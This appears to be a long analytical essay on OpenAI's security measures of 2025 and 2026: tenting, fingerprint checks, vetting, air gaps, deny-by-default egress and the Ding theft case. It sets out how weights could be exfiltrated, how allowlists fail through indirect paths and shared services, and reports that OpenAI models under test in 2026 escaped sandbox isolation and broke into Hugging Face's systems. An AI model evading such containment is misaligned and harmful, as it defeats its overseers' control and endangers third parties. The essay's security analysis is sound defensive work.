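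SiliconANGLE wrote that compartmentalization made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, and City AM wrote that it frustrated some teams. Neither article names a delayed project or gives a number. The effect is still plausible, because a researcher outside a tent can't point out that an experiment has already failed elsewhere in the company, or reuse a technique that would help with their own model. People who spoke to Reuters in 2026 said more generally that added security controls could take up engineers' time and slow work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Reuters added that the comparatively open research practices at OpenAI and Anthropic help them recruit and encourage creative work.

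Secrecy can also harm trust between colleagues. Chen, who worked in high-frequency trading before he joined OpenAI in 2018, told Core Memory that he had disliked the secrecy and distrust there. When people discovered something, he said, their first instinct was to keep it from as many others as possible, because their worth depended on what they knew, and colleagues didn't trust each other much. He wasn't talking about tenting, but a tent gives its members a similar advantage over the people outside it. Chen also said it was important for all 500 research staff to understand the company's main priorities. With tenting, he would have to explain those priorities without describing some of the projects that serve them.

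OpenAI's growth, as well as tenting, may have slowed work between teams. When Tworek joined in 2019, the company had about 30 people, and he could walk around and talk to all of them. He blamed the company's growth and its organisation chart for giving each team fixed research boundaries, according to a summary of an interview with him on the site Stellar Moments. The summary is a weak source for his exact words, but the explanation is reasonable. OpenAI grew from 1,000 employees to 3,000 in a year, which would make it hard to coordinate teams even without secrecy rules.

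### What French-Owen saw

Calvin French-Owen published his essay under his own name on 15 July 2025, about a week after the Financial Times article. He had worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and left on good terms. His time there included the last months of the Strawberry project, the release of R1 and most of the reported clampdown.

Some of what he wrote fits the newspaper's report. He called OpenAI "a very secretive place" and said he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company ran almost entirely on the chat service Slack, with a handful of workspaces that had different permissions, the sort of separation a tent needs. However, he never mentioned tents, fingerprint scanners or being read in. He attributed the secrecy instead to reporters and people on Twitter, who followed the company so closely that he regularly read in the press about things OpenAI had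 not yet announced to its own staff. He said revenue and spending figures were "more closely guarded" than other information.

Other parts of the essay describe a company with few internal barriers. When French-Owen's team needed help to launch Codex, a coding agent, it asked the managers of ChatGPT, and two experienced engineers joined the next day. He saw three or four competing Codex prototypes and about half a dozen code libraries that did much the same job. He attributed this duplication to a culture in which people started projects without asking permission. That he knew about the rival prototypes also suggests that tenting was not the cause. He also knew of several product areas that OpenAI had not announced.

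Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* made French-Owen's essay sound closer to the Financial Times report than it is. The article described information as "strictly compartmentalized" inside Slack, but French-Owen mentioned only a few workspaces and their permissions, which many ordinary companies have.

French-Owen doesn't contradict the newspaper either. He built a product for customers, and he warned that his essay was a "little window" into a big company whose research and product teams worked very differently. If the tents worked, an engineer outside them would notice little beyond the occasional channel he couldn't open. His essay is good evidence that tenting did not govern the daily work of a large part of OpenAI in the first half of 2025, but it contains almost nothing about the researchers who were developing the successors to o1.

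French-Owen's account also shows that the shared code repository Reuters's sources complained about in November 2026 did not disappear with the clampdown. Writing about the months in which OpenAI was supposedly tightening its controls, he described a "giant monorepo", the industry's term for such a repository, although he didn't discuss who could read which parts of it. The five sources said in AsiaOne's version of the report that in the past OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-storage service. Some employees worried that a determined person could find crucial information there.

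The code was so dense and complicated that it may once have put off intruders. AsiaOne notes that AI agents can now sift through that amount of material, which makes a carelessly filed secret easier to find in 2026 than it was during the Strawberry project. Staff search tools can also make such secrets easier to find. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an engineer with bugging an OpenAI conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer had used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' travel to Saudi Arabia. Such a tool keeps tented information from other staff only if OpenAI has set the permissions correctly on every document the tool can read.

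The two accounts can both be true if OpenAI keeps a few strict tents inside a fairly open engineering company. OpenAI told Reuters essentially this when it said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories. It is unclear how OpenAI decides what counts as sensitive. A training method can leave traces in the ordinary code around it, such as the name of a setting or a comment about why an earlier version failed, and an engineer outside the tent may be able to read those.

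### What OpenAI had already said

OpenAI had announced the principle behind tenting more than a year before the Financial Times reported on the practice. On 21 May 2024, for a summit on AI safety in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) published ten practices it said it actively used. One was a need-to-know rule covering the systems where it trains models and what it called "high-value algorithmic secrets". Under such a rule, people get access only if their work requires it, however trusted or senior they are.

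Reuters saw the internal document about Strawberry in the same month, May 2024. The leak suggests that OpenAI either did not apply its restrictions to research plans or applied them without success. It doesn't prove the claim false, because the document described what OpenAI planned to do with the models, and the company had promised only to restrict its most valuable methods.

A second statement, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), followed on 16 September 2024, four days after the company released the preview of o1. OpenAI said it was adopting the recommendations of a board committee that had spent 90 days reviewing its safety and security. It also said it was "pursuing expanded internal information segmentation". Segmentation is broader than tenting, since it could mean splitting up a database without restricting what employees discuss. The wording implies that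 OpenAI already had some segmentation and had not finished expanding it. The company set no deadline and named no method, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept the promise. Nine months later, when French-Owen left, most of the code was still in one repository.

The 2025 report added little about OpenAI's policy to those two statements, beyond the staff's name for the practice and the fact that OpenAI had used it on a project the public could identify. Its evidence that the practice was strict was more valuable. A company can announce a need-to-know rule and do no more than set a few folder permissions, but a rule about who may talk in a shared office interferes with everyone's day, and people seldom complain about rules that nobody enforces. The evidence mostly concerns o1, though. Nobody has reported which projects OpenAI tented in 2025, or whether R1's release led it to tent more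 of them.

The 2025 coverage also did not mention what happened to employees who broke the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI fired three researchers around the start of October 2026 for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which also raises the question of whether rules against leaks can hide safety problems from the public. At least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nobody has linked the firings to a tent, but they show that OpenAI researchers can lose their jobs over access to information.

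## Fingerprint checks, staff vetting and data centre security

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI used fingerprint checks to keep everyone except a restricted project's named staff out of the rooms where they worked. It also reported that the company had vetted staff more closely and strengthened security at its data centres.

### How a fingerprint check works

To enrol an employee, the company scans their finger, and software finds the points where ridges end or split in two. It saves the points' positions and directions as a template, usually without keeping the image. When the employee later touches the reader at a door, the software finds the same kinds of points, lines them up with the template and scores how well they match. The door unlocks if the score is above a threshold.

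Two readings of the same finger are never identical, because people press harder or softer, turn the finger slightly or have dry skin, so any threshold for accepting a match will produce some errors. Raising the threshold admits fewer strangers whose prints resemble an employee's (false matches) but turns away more employees (false rejections). Suppose 3,000 employees each use a reader four times a day. If 1% of their attempts fail, there are 120 false rejections a day. If a stricter threshold raises that to 3%, there are 360, and guards who have to deal with that many will probably start waving people through.

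The risk from false matches depends on how many templates the software searches. Assume that 1 in 100,000 comparisons between different people's fingers gives a false match, and that the comparisons are independent. A stranger's chance of matching at least one of *n* enrolled people is then

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*.

If the door has only a fingerprint reader and the software searches all 3,000 employees, the chance is about 3%. If the stranger must first present a badge, the software compares the finger with that badge holder's template alone, and the chance falls to 0.001%. A stranger who can try all ten fingers does about ten times better in most cases:

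| Templates searched | One finger | Ten fingers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the badge holder) | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100 (the staff of one laboratory) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3,000 (the whole company) | 3% | 26% |

A fingerprint check is much safer when used with a badge than when used instead of one. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI's fingerprint readers also require a badge.

Adding a fingerprint check to a badge system mainly prevents employees from lending their access and thieves from getting in with a found badge alone. A determined attacker can mould a copy of someone's print, but this takes far more effort than borrowing a card, and some scanners test for signs of living skin to prevent it. The check also gives investigators a more reliable record of who entered a room and when.

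A fingerprint check doesn't prevent tailgating, in which someone follows an authorised person through an open door. The airlocks that Wilkins described would help prevent this, if they exist. The check also doesn't stop attackers who get in over the network, such as the hacker who accessed OpenAI's staff forum in 2023. It admits every authorised person, regardless of what they plan to do inside.

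### The Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, is a good test of how much a fingerprint check would have helped, because it involves a lent badge. Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for its AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He avoided immediate detection by pasting material from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files. During the same period he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, without telling Google about either.

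Google already had guards, cameras and floors restricted to certain badges. It also compared door records with network logins to flag any employee who badged in at one place while logging in from another. On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his American office while Ding was in China. Prosecutors told the jury that the colleague was Ding's former intern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Google discovered this on 29 December, when its investigators watched footage from the entrance.

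A fingerprint reader at that entrance would have stopped the colleague from checking in as Ding, but one on a laboratory door, which is closer to most descriptions of OpenAI's readers, would not have. Neither would have prevented the copying, because Ding used his own account and had uploaded most of the files seven months before the colleague used his badge.

The best case for the fingerprint check is that a failed scan on 4 December might have prompted Google to search Ding's network history, which it did only at the end of the month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* cites trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. Google might have prevented that download by searching earlier. But by 8 December it had already caught him uploading more files from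 China. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

Tighter limits on who could open the files would probably have done more. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that, according to Ding's lawyers, over 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to people whose jobs related to them. Even by the prosecutors' account, Ding took designs for Google's own TPU chips, although his job included improving the efficiency of GPUs, a different kind of chip. A strict need-to-know rule might have kept some of the TPU files from him.

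A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction.

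### Stricter vetting

The Financial Times had already reported on 19 June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies had begun to screen employees and recruits more strictly, because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to get at their data. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* attributes the claim to people working directly with the companies, which could include consultants who sell such checks. The venture capital firm Sequoia was also encouraging companies it had invested in to vet staff more. Sequoia had its own reasons to look careful, since US lawmakers had questioned it the previous year about its investments in Chinese technology, according to Asia Financial.

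The US government had been pressing companies to tighten security. Asia Financial describes two years of escalating warnings from Washington about Chinese espionage, and in 2024 the authorities warned start-ups in particular. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its vetting in "recent months", so this was either a further step or the continuation of an effort more than a year old. Neither report makes clear what OpenAI checks, how often, or how many people have failed.

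*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about hiring people to catch insiders, compares two OpenAI job advertisements. In early 2024, about a year before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI was already looking for an insider risk investigator to investigate its own employees, and asked for at least three years' experience. By late 2026 it was asking for eight years, a US government security clearance, and skill with software that flags unusual behaviour by staff, for a base salary of up to $500,000.

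The large increase in hiring came later. Revelio Labs, an employment data company, counted 9 such hires at OpenAI in 2025 and 22 in 2026, according to Huxiu. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic's count rose from 9 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026. Without a 2024 figure for OpenAI, it is impossible to tell whether DeepSeek's release changed OpenAI's hiring. The jump in 2026 may owe more to that year's leaks and arrests. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies were recruiting from American intelligence agencies.

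Background checks at the time of hiring cannot detect conflicts of interest that arise later. Ding signed his Google contract in February 2019, and the Chinese start-up began emailing him about a job in June 2022. Regular checks on outside work might have done better, because by April 2023 the start-up's chief executive was telling investors that Ding was its technology chief. Google learned of his outside work only after he had pitched his own company at a conference in Beijing.

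### Vetting and nationality

Screening prompted by fear of Chinese espionage can easily turn into suspicion of Chinese staff. Voice of America headlined its account of the 2024 report *Silicon Valley steps up screening on Chinese employees to counter espionage*, although the article opens by describing checks on employees and applicants in general. OpenAI has not published its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether it vets some nationalities more heavily than others.

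Foreign ties are relevant to staff vetting because a government can pressure citizens abroad through relatives at home, and can offer them money or status to return. Ding applied to a Shanghai talent programme. Prosecutors say China uses such programmes to reward people for bringing back research.

Nationality alone is a very poor guide to who is a spy, however. If 500 of OpenAI's employees came from one country and one of them was a spy, a rule that treated all 500 as suspects would be wrong about 499 of them. It would also miss any spies the same government had recruited from other countries, and make OpenAI less attractive to researchers it needs. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, of the company's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset"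 and asked for a faster path to citizenship for them.

Dwoskin and colleagues also described the engineer whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 with bugging an OpenAI conference room. He is a Saudi national, so extra checks on Chinese staff would not have covered him. When OpenAI hired him in 2025, he had studied at MIT, worked at Meta, held a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. He would have looked like an excellent candidate in an ordinary background check. If the charge is true, then in the year of its reported clampdown OpenAI hired a man who went on to bug one of its conference rooms.

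The courts have had similar doubts about reasoning from nationality. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. When he dismissed the espionage counts, he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He said the evidence suggested only that Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

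Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that risk-based vetting would let American AI companies protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers. For OpenAI, a fair version might apply the same checks to everyone who joins a sensitive project, regardless of nationality, and look for undisclosed jobs, unexplained money and unusual copying, which were the warning signs in Ding's case. Such checks can still intrude on private life. Huxiu reports that security specialists have recommended looking into employees' finances and social contacts, and even using lie detectors, though it doesn't say that OpenAI has done so.

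### Data centres

Guards and scanners at OpenAI's offices don't protect the data centres where the weights are held on machines running the model. Toner estimates that a leading model takes up several terabytes, which can fit on a pocket-sized drive. A technician with enough time and access to the right machine could, in principle, carry the model out by hand.

OpenAI had discussed this threat in its 3 May 2024 post on secure infrastructure. The post listed conventional measures against insiders at data centres: fortified buildings, access controls, round-the-clock monitoring, bans on carrying data-bearing devices in or out, rules for destroying data, and two-person rules. Under a two-person rule, nobody can do certain work alone, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Companies can apply the same rule to requests to access model weights.

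The post also proposed research into less common measures, including a remote "kill switch" that would cut off a data centre or wipe its data if an intruder got in, and better supply chain verification to prevent the delivery of servers that had been tampered with. OpenAI also wanted AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were loaded, and that only authorised chips could decrypt, so that a technician who stole a disk could not run the file on any other machine. OpenAI warned that the technology was young and its success "far from given".

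These were goals for the industry, not a description of OpenAI's own buildings. The company wrote that reaching them at the scale of advanced AI "will require research, investment, and commitment" and that it was building and investing towards them, but it did not say which it had in place.

The 2025 reporting covers very little of this. The Decoder mentions stricter entry rules at data centres, which would come under access controls, the most ordinary item on the 2024 list. Nobody reported a device ban, a two-person rule or a kill switch. It was also not reported which data centres the stricter rules covered, which is important because OpenAI has relied heavily on data centres run by other companies.

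### Nakasone and Stuckey

SiliconANGLE and The Decoder both mention the appointments of Paul Nakasone, who joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, and Dane Stuckey, who became its chief information security officer that October. Stuckey had held the same kind of post at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for American military and intelligence agencies. Both men joined OpenAI before DeepSeek released R1.

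The Decoder describes Nakasone and Stuckey as hires with military backgrounds, but the only background it gives for Stuckey is his job at Palantir. Nakasone is a board member, so he oversees OpenAI's security policy but does not run it. He sat on the board committee behind the company's September 2024 security update. Stuckey's appointment is better evidence of a change in daily practice, because a chief information security officer can set rules for staff and spend money on enforcing them. He had been in the job for about three months when DeepSeek released R1, so some of the changes that the Financial Times's sources attributed to DeepSeek may have been the ordinary work of a new security chief.

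## Offline systems and blocked outbound connections

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers and blocked unapproved outbound connections. Both measures address theft over a network, which guards and fingerprint readers don't stop. "Offline" can describe several arrangements, and the protection depends on which one is meant. OpenAI had published the rule on outbound connections more than a year before the newspaper's article.

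### What "offline" can mean

The strictest arrangement is an air gap. A glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) defines two systems as air-gapped if they have no physical connection and exchange no data automatically. People have to move files between them by hand, typically on a drive. An attacker on the internet can't reach an air-gapped computer without an accomplice inside or an infected drive that somebody plugs in.

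Administrators can also manage a network remotely when it has no route to the internet. A large computing cluster needs constant attention because machines fail and software needs updating, and doing all of that in person with a portable drive would be inconvenient. Administrators therefore log in through a separate management network. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to use that network to get in and take data out, even though the machines in the cluster can't open a web page.

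Restricted egress is looser still. The computer has a working route to the internet, and a firewall or similar software controls which connections may use it. This protects the data only as long as the rule is right, the firewall enforces it and nobody has made a careless exception. A mistyped setting can open the route in seconds, whereas an air-gapped computer stays offline until someone physically connects it to a network.

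Even specialists use "air gap" inconsistently. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group that sets rules for website security certificates, were still debating a definition by email in 2022 (Josefowitz, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, 2022). One option was to add "or wirelessly" to the standard wording, which mentions only physical connections and could let a computer with Wi-Fi count as air-gapped. The *logical perimeter* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, uses "air gap" for the point where a person reviews a system's output before it goes any further. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists "logical air gaps" as a third type alongside two kinds of physical separation. A logical air gap usually means that software separates systems on a shared network, so a salesperson could stretch the term to cover limits on outbound connections.

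The conflicting 2025 retellings mix up these arrangements. The computers in McKay's version could be air-gapped or remotely managed. The approval rule in The Decoder's version is restricted egress, since an air-gapped machine has no connection to approve. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that "much of" OpenAI's proprietary technology was on air-gapped infrastructure, but it also describes a rule for outbound connections.

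If the newspaper's sources were right about both the offline computers and the egress rule, the two measures probably applied to different systems, because a computer with no network link doesn't need a rule about which connections it may open. No retelling makes clear which technology was on which systems.

### What OpenAI could keep offline

OpenAI had explained its view of air gaps in its post on secure infrastructure on 3 May 2024. It called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that "underplays the design and compromises required" for services that have to be connected. It preferred what it called flexible network isolation, which lets AI systems "work offline", meaning separated from untrusted networks, including the internet. It wrote that the networks used to manage the machines would need similar protection.

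OpenAI's use of "offline" therefore includes remotely managed networks. If the Financial Times's sources used the word the same way, the offline computers of 2025 may have been cut off from the internet but still connected to other OpenAI systems. This setup would seriously hinder an outside attacker, but it would do much less to stop an employee or someone using an employee's stolen login.

In the footnotes to the same post, OpenAI gave two examples of assets that can stay off the internet. One is a root certificate authority, whose secret key sits at the top of the system that browsers use to check websites. Its owner can isolate the key permanently and split it into fragments that several people must combine to use it. The other is a "cold wallet", which holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Owners need these keys only occasionally, for example to sign a new certificate or move money,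 whereas a model's weights are used to compute every token of every answer.

Whether an asset can go offline depends on how often people need it and from where. OpenAI has never published a list of which assets it keeps offline, so the answers below are inferences from how it uses each one.

| Asset | Could OpenAI keep it offline? |
|---|---|
| Weights of models on sale | No. Customers' requests have to reach the machines that hold them |
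| Weights of models in training | Off the internet, often. Behind an air gap, only with difficulty, because researchers start and watch training runs from their desks |
| Backup copies and retired models | Yes. Nobody needs them from day to day |
| Master keys for encryption | Largely, although systems that decrypt data all day need some keys within reach |
| Training methods in written form | Yes, but researchers also need the same methods as code on the training clusters |

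Taking one copy of a model offline achieves little if another stays online, because a thief will target the copy that is easier to reach. Offline storage is therefore most useful for models OpenAI has not released, provided every copy is offline. Even then, it hinders some research, since a model that searches the web or uses online tools is hard to test without a connection. OpenAI conceded in the May post that its preferred isolation would not suit "Internet-facing tools".

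People can still use a powerful model on a closed network if they are all on that network too. In August 2025, seven weeks after the Financial Times article, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1. The laboratory had moved Venado earlier that year to a classified network, where researchers from the US nuclear weapons laboratories share it. OpenAI was right that nearly all of the benefit of weights comes from online use, but Los Alamos is an exception. Because o3 also stayed online, the arrangement left OpenAI and the US government with one more copy to guard.

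### How deny-by-default egress works

Most networks let a program connect to any address that nobody has forbidden. Deny-by-default egress reverses this. Suppose a training job on one of OpenAI's clusters needs a software library from a public website:

1. The program asks to open a connection to the website's address.
2. Before any of the program's data leaves, network software compares the address with the allowlist, the list of destinations that OpenAI has approved.
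3. If the address is on the list, the connection passes, and the website's replies can come back.
4. If the address is not on the list, the software drops the request. The program reports an error or waits until it gives up. The researcher then has to get the destination approved or find the library somewhere else.

The same check applies when an intruder tries to send a stolen file to a server abroad. The security team doesn't have to know about that server in advance, as it would if it kept a list of forbidden addresses. This is the rule's main advantage, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes.

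OpenAI runs its research jobs with Kubernetes, a widely used system for spreading work over many machines. Kubernetes allows all of a job's traffic unless a network policy covers that job, according to *Get started with Kubernetes network policy*, a guide from the network security software company Tigera. Kubernetes also needs a plug-in to enforce policies, and without one even a well-written policy has no effect.

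Several policies can apply to the same job, and Kubernetes' official documentation, *Network Policies*, explains that their permissions add up. If one policy allows a job to reach two destinations and another allows 500 different ones, the job can reach all 502. To block outbound connections by default across a whole cluster, OpenAI would have to make sure that at least one policy covers each job and that no policy is too broad.

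An allowlist also works only on the systems it covers. Linwei Ding, for example, uploaded Google's files from his work laptop, so a rule that covered only the company's computing clusters would not have stopped him. Companies rarely restrict ordinary laptops to a short allowlist, because employees need the web for their jobs. Preventing a case like Ding's therefore depends on limiting how much an employee can copy from a protected system to a laptop.

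### A policy from June 2024

On 5 June 2024, thirteen months before the Financial Times article, OpenAI described the egress rule in its post on research infrastructure. "We adopt a deny-by-default egress policy", it wrote, explaining that its research environment allowed outbound traffic only to specific internet destinations chosen in advance. The May post had mostly set out goals, but in June OpenAI described what it called its current architecture and said that a leading security consultancy had tested the research environment by trying to break in.

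OpenAI kept the allowlist short by using private links, which are direct routes inside Azure, the Microsoft cloud service on which it had built its research systems. A training cluster could fetch weights from storage over a private link without crossing the internet. Staff reached the research environment through a VPN, an encrypted connection from their own computers. The environment was not air-gapped, because employees connected to it from elsewhere and approved traffic could leave it.

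When the Financial Times story appeared, SiliconANGLE listed the "deny-by-default" approach among "other new measures". Cryptopolitan put "deny-by-default egress policy" in quotation marks, the exact words OpenAI had used in a June 2024 post. This could be a coincidence, since the phrase is common among engineers. More probably, whoever described the measure to the Financial Times had the same policy in mind, or the newspaper took the wording from OpenAI's post.

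OpenAI's 2024 policy covered the research environment, and by 2025 the company may have extended it to office networks or to the systems that serve customers. Wilkins wrote that the company's computers in general need approval for external connections, which would fit such an extension, but overstated the isolation in the same sentence.

It's also possible that OpenAI kept the rule as it was and applied it more strictly. In 2024 it wrote that research sometimes made it "vital to allow exceptions", with other controls to compensate. After DeepSeek released R1, a more cautious security team could have refused more requests for exceptions and deleted old entries from the allowlist. That would fit the account of the source who said the episode had made OpenAI "much more rigorous". Outsiders can't check this because nobody has published how many destinations or exceptions OpenAI allowed before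 and after the release.

The simplest explanation is that later reports presented an existing control as new. The Financial Times was describing an effort that began in 2024, so its list of measures could properly include a policy from June of that year, and writers who condensed the article could easily have presented them all as new. This explains the matching wording without assuming an unreported change. OpenAI may also have tightened the rule, but the rule itself is poor evidence of a response to DeepSeek, because OpenAI had described it seven months before R1 came out.

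### Destinations and volume

An allowlist limits where data can go, but not how much. Data could still leave through any approved destination that accepts uploads, or through any gap in the rule.

The amount of data matters because weights are so large. One terabyte of weights, less than the several terabytes that Toner estimated for a leading model, is eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

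| What leaves | Size in bytes | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 trillion | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A large collection of code | 1 billion | 8 seconds | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| A note of algorithmic secrets | 10,000 | Under 0.0001 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

A speed limit can stretch the theft of weights from an afternoon to three months, giving the security team many chances to notice it. The limit doesn't protect the note, which gets out in under a tenth of a second even at the slowest speed. Anthropic announced early limits of this kind on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that these limits take advantage of the weights' size to make them harder to steal.

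Such a limit has to apply to a cluster's total outbound traffic. If 100 machines may each send one megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can split the file into 100 parts and finish sending it in 22 hours.

Limits on outbound data are also harder to set on systems that serve customers. If a group of servers writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the answers alone come to four megabytes a second. A limit just high enough to let them through would also let a terabyte out in about three days. Research clusters have less reason to send large amounts of data outside the company, so it can set a much lower limit there without disrupting work.

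In June 2024, OpenAI didn't mention a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, and the 2025 retellings don't mention one either. OpenAI did say in 2024 that it was withholding details of how it detected attacks, so it may have watched for large transfers without saying so. If OpenAI had only the allowlist, an intruder who found one usable way out could have sent the weights as fast as the connection allowed.

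### The network changes of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the internet despite the controls that were supposed to isolate them.

OpenAI still had its egress rule at that point. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published online before the incident, states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting the systems around it. OpenAI listed this control under insider threats, next to staff screening and training, which suggests it was mainly concerned about employees who might misuse a model or take its weights, rather than about what its models might do.

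On 18 August, OpenAI announced stricter isolation in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it had stopped its most advanced models from running in any research-cluster job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

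OpenAI wrote that it had designed the new network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service "does not, by itself, allow for unauthorized access to the internet". It would have had little reason to announce this if the previous design had already met that standard, so at least some parts of the research environment had probably depended on a single barrier, or on barriers that could fail together. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them.

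In a technical report eight days later, OpenAI said it now required two separate layers of network isolation for risky jobs, one around the sandbox and another in the cluster's infrastructure. If an attacker had a 1% chance of getting through each layer and the layers were independent, the chance of getting through both would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If both layers relied on the same service and the attacker could take it over, the chance might be close to 1% again, so removing shared services is as important as adding layers.

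In the report, OpenAI wrote that it was narrowing or removing outbound access across its research clusters and restricting what remained to "a tightly controlled set of approved destinations". But it had said in a June 2024 post that traffic could already go only to approved destinations. The allowlist may have grown since then, or some clusters may never have followed the rule as strictly as the post implied.

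A third possibility, which has more support in the report, is that the earlier rule may have controlled direct connections to the internet much better than indirect ones. If a job is allowed to contact an internal service that is allowed to contact the internet, the job has a possible way out even though its own allowlist contains no outside address. OpenAI said it was limiting such indirect paths, including those through shared services and private network links. In 2024 it had presented private links as a way to keep the allowlist short. They do shorten the list, but every system at the far end of a link then needs protection as good as the cluster's own.

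Under the new design, risky jobs are not allowed direct or indirect internet access. If they need material from the web, they can get it only through a service that keeps stored copies. This is closer to OpenAI's 2024 idea of working offline than anything it had previously described for its research clusters, but it isn't an air gap, because the sandbox and the service exchange data automatically. OpenAI also listed detection of unusually large transfers among the protections on approved connections, which partly addresses the problem of volume.

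A speed limit on outbound data that delays the theft of a terabyte of model weights by three months would barely slow a model attacking someone else's computer, because the model may need to send only a few short commands. Preventing such an attack depends on blocking the connection altogether. This helps explain why OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its network to contain its models, although it had a rule suited to keeping files from leaving.

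OpenAI was reluctant to describe the changes as a response to the incident. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", referring to the AI company whose systems its models had broken into. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* similarly reported that OpenAI presented them as part of a broader tightening for more capable models. In the technical report, OpenAI made the connection much more plainly, saying that its plan followed from the findings of its investigation. Both motives were probably real. OpenAI had also concluded that month that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it applied the strictest safeguards to work on it.

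The 2026 changes also suggest that the 2025 tightening was limited. Even if OpenAI extended its egress rule or applied it more strictly in 2025, it left outbound access across its research clusters that it had to narrow or remove in 2026. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments.

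## Staff and leaders who already have access

A rule against unapproved outbound connections helps keep a model's weights inside OpenAI, but people can do harm with a model that never leaves. An employee could ask an unreleased model to find holes in a bank's software. One of the company's leaders could do the same with far more computing power and less scrutiny. The Financial Times presented OpenAI's measures as protection against theft, and most of them do little to prevent misuse by employees or leaders.

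Staff can often do more with a model than customers can. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies advanced AI, notes that employees of AI companies get "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails. A customer who asks ChatGPT for help with a cyberattack can expect a refusal, but an employee with a helpful-only model may get help.

Judging by how each measure works, the reported controls affect theft and misuse very differently:

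| Measure | Theft by an outsider or employee | Misuse by an employee | Misuse by a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | Reduces it | Reduces it, if people outside the tent can't use the model | May make it easier to hide |
| Fingerprint checks | Reduce physical theft | Little effect on people allowed into the room | Almost no effect |
| Staff vetting | Reduces theft by employees | Reduces it somewhat | Little effect, unless someone also vets the leaders |
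| Offline systems and blocked outbound connections | Reduce theft over a network | Hinder misuse that needs the internet | The same, unless the leader can order an exception |
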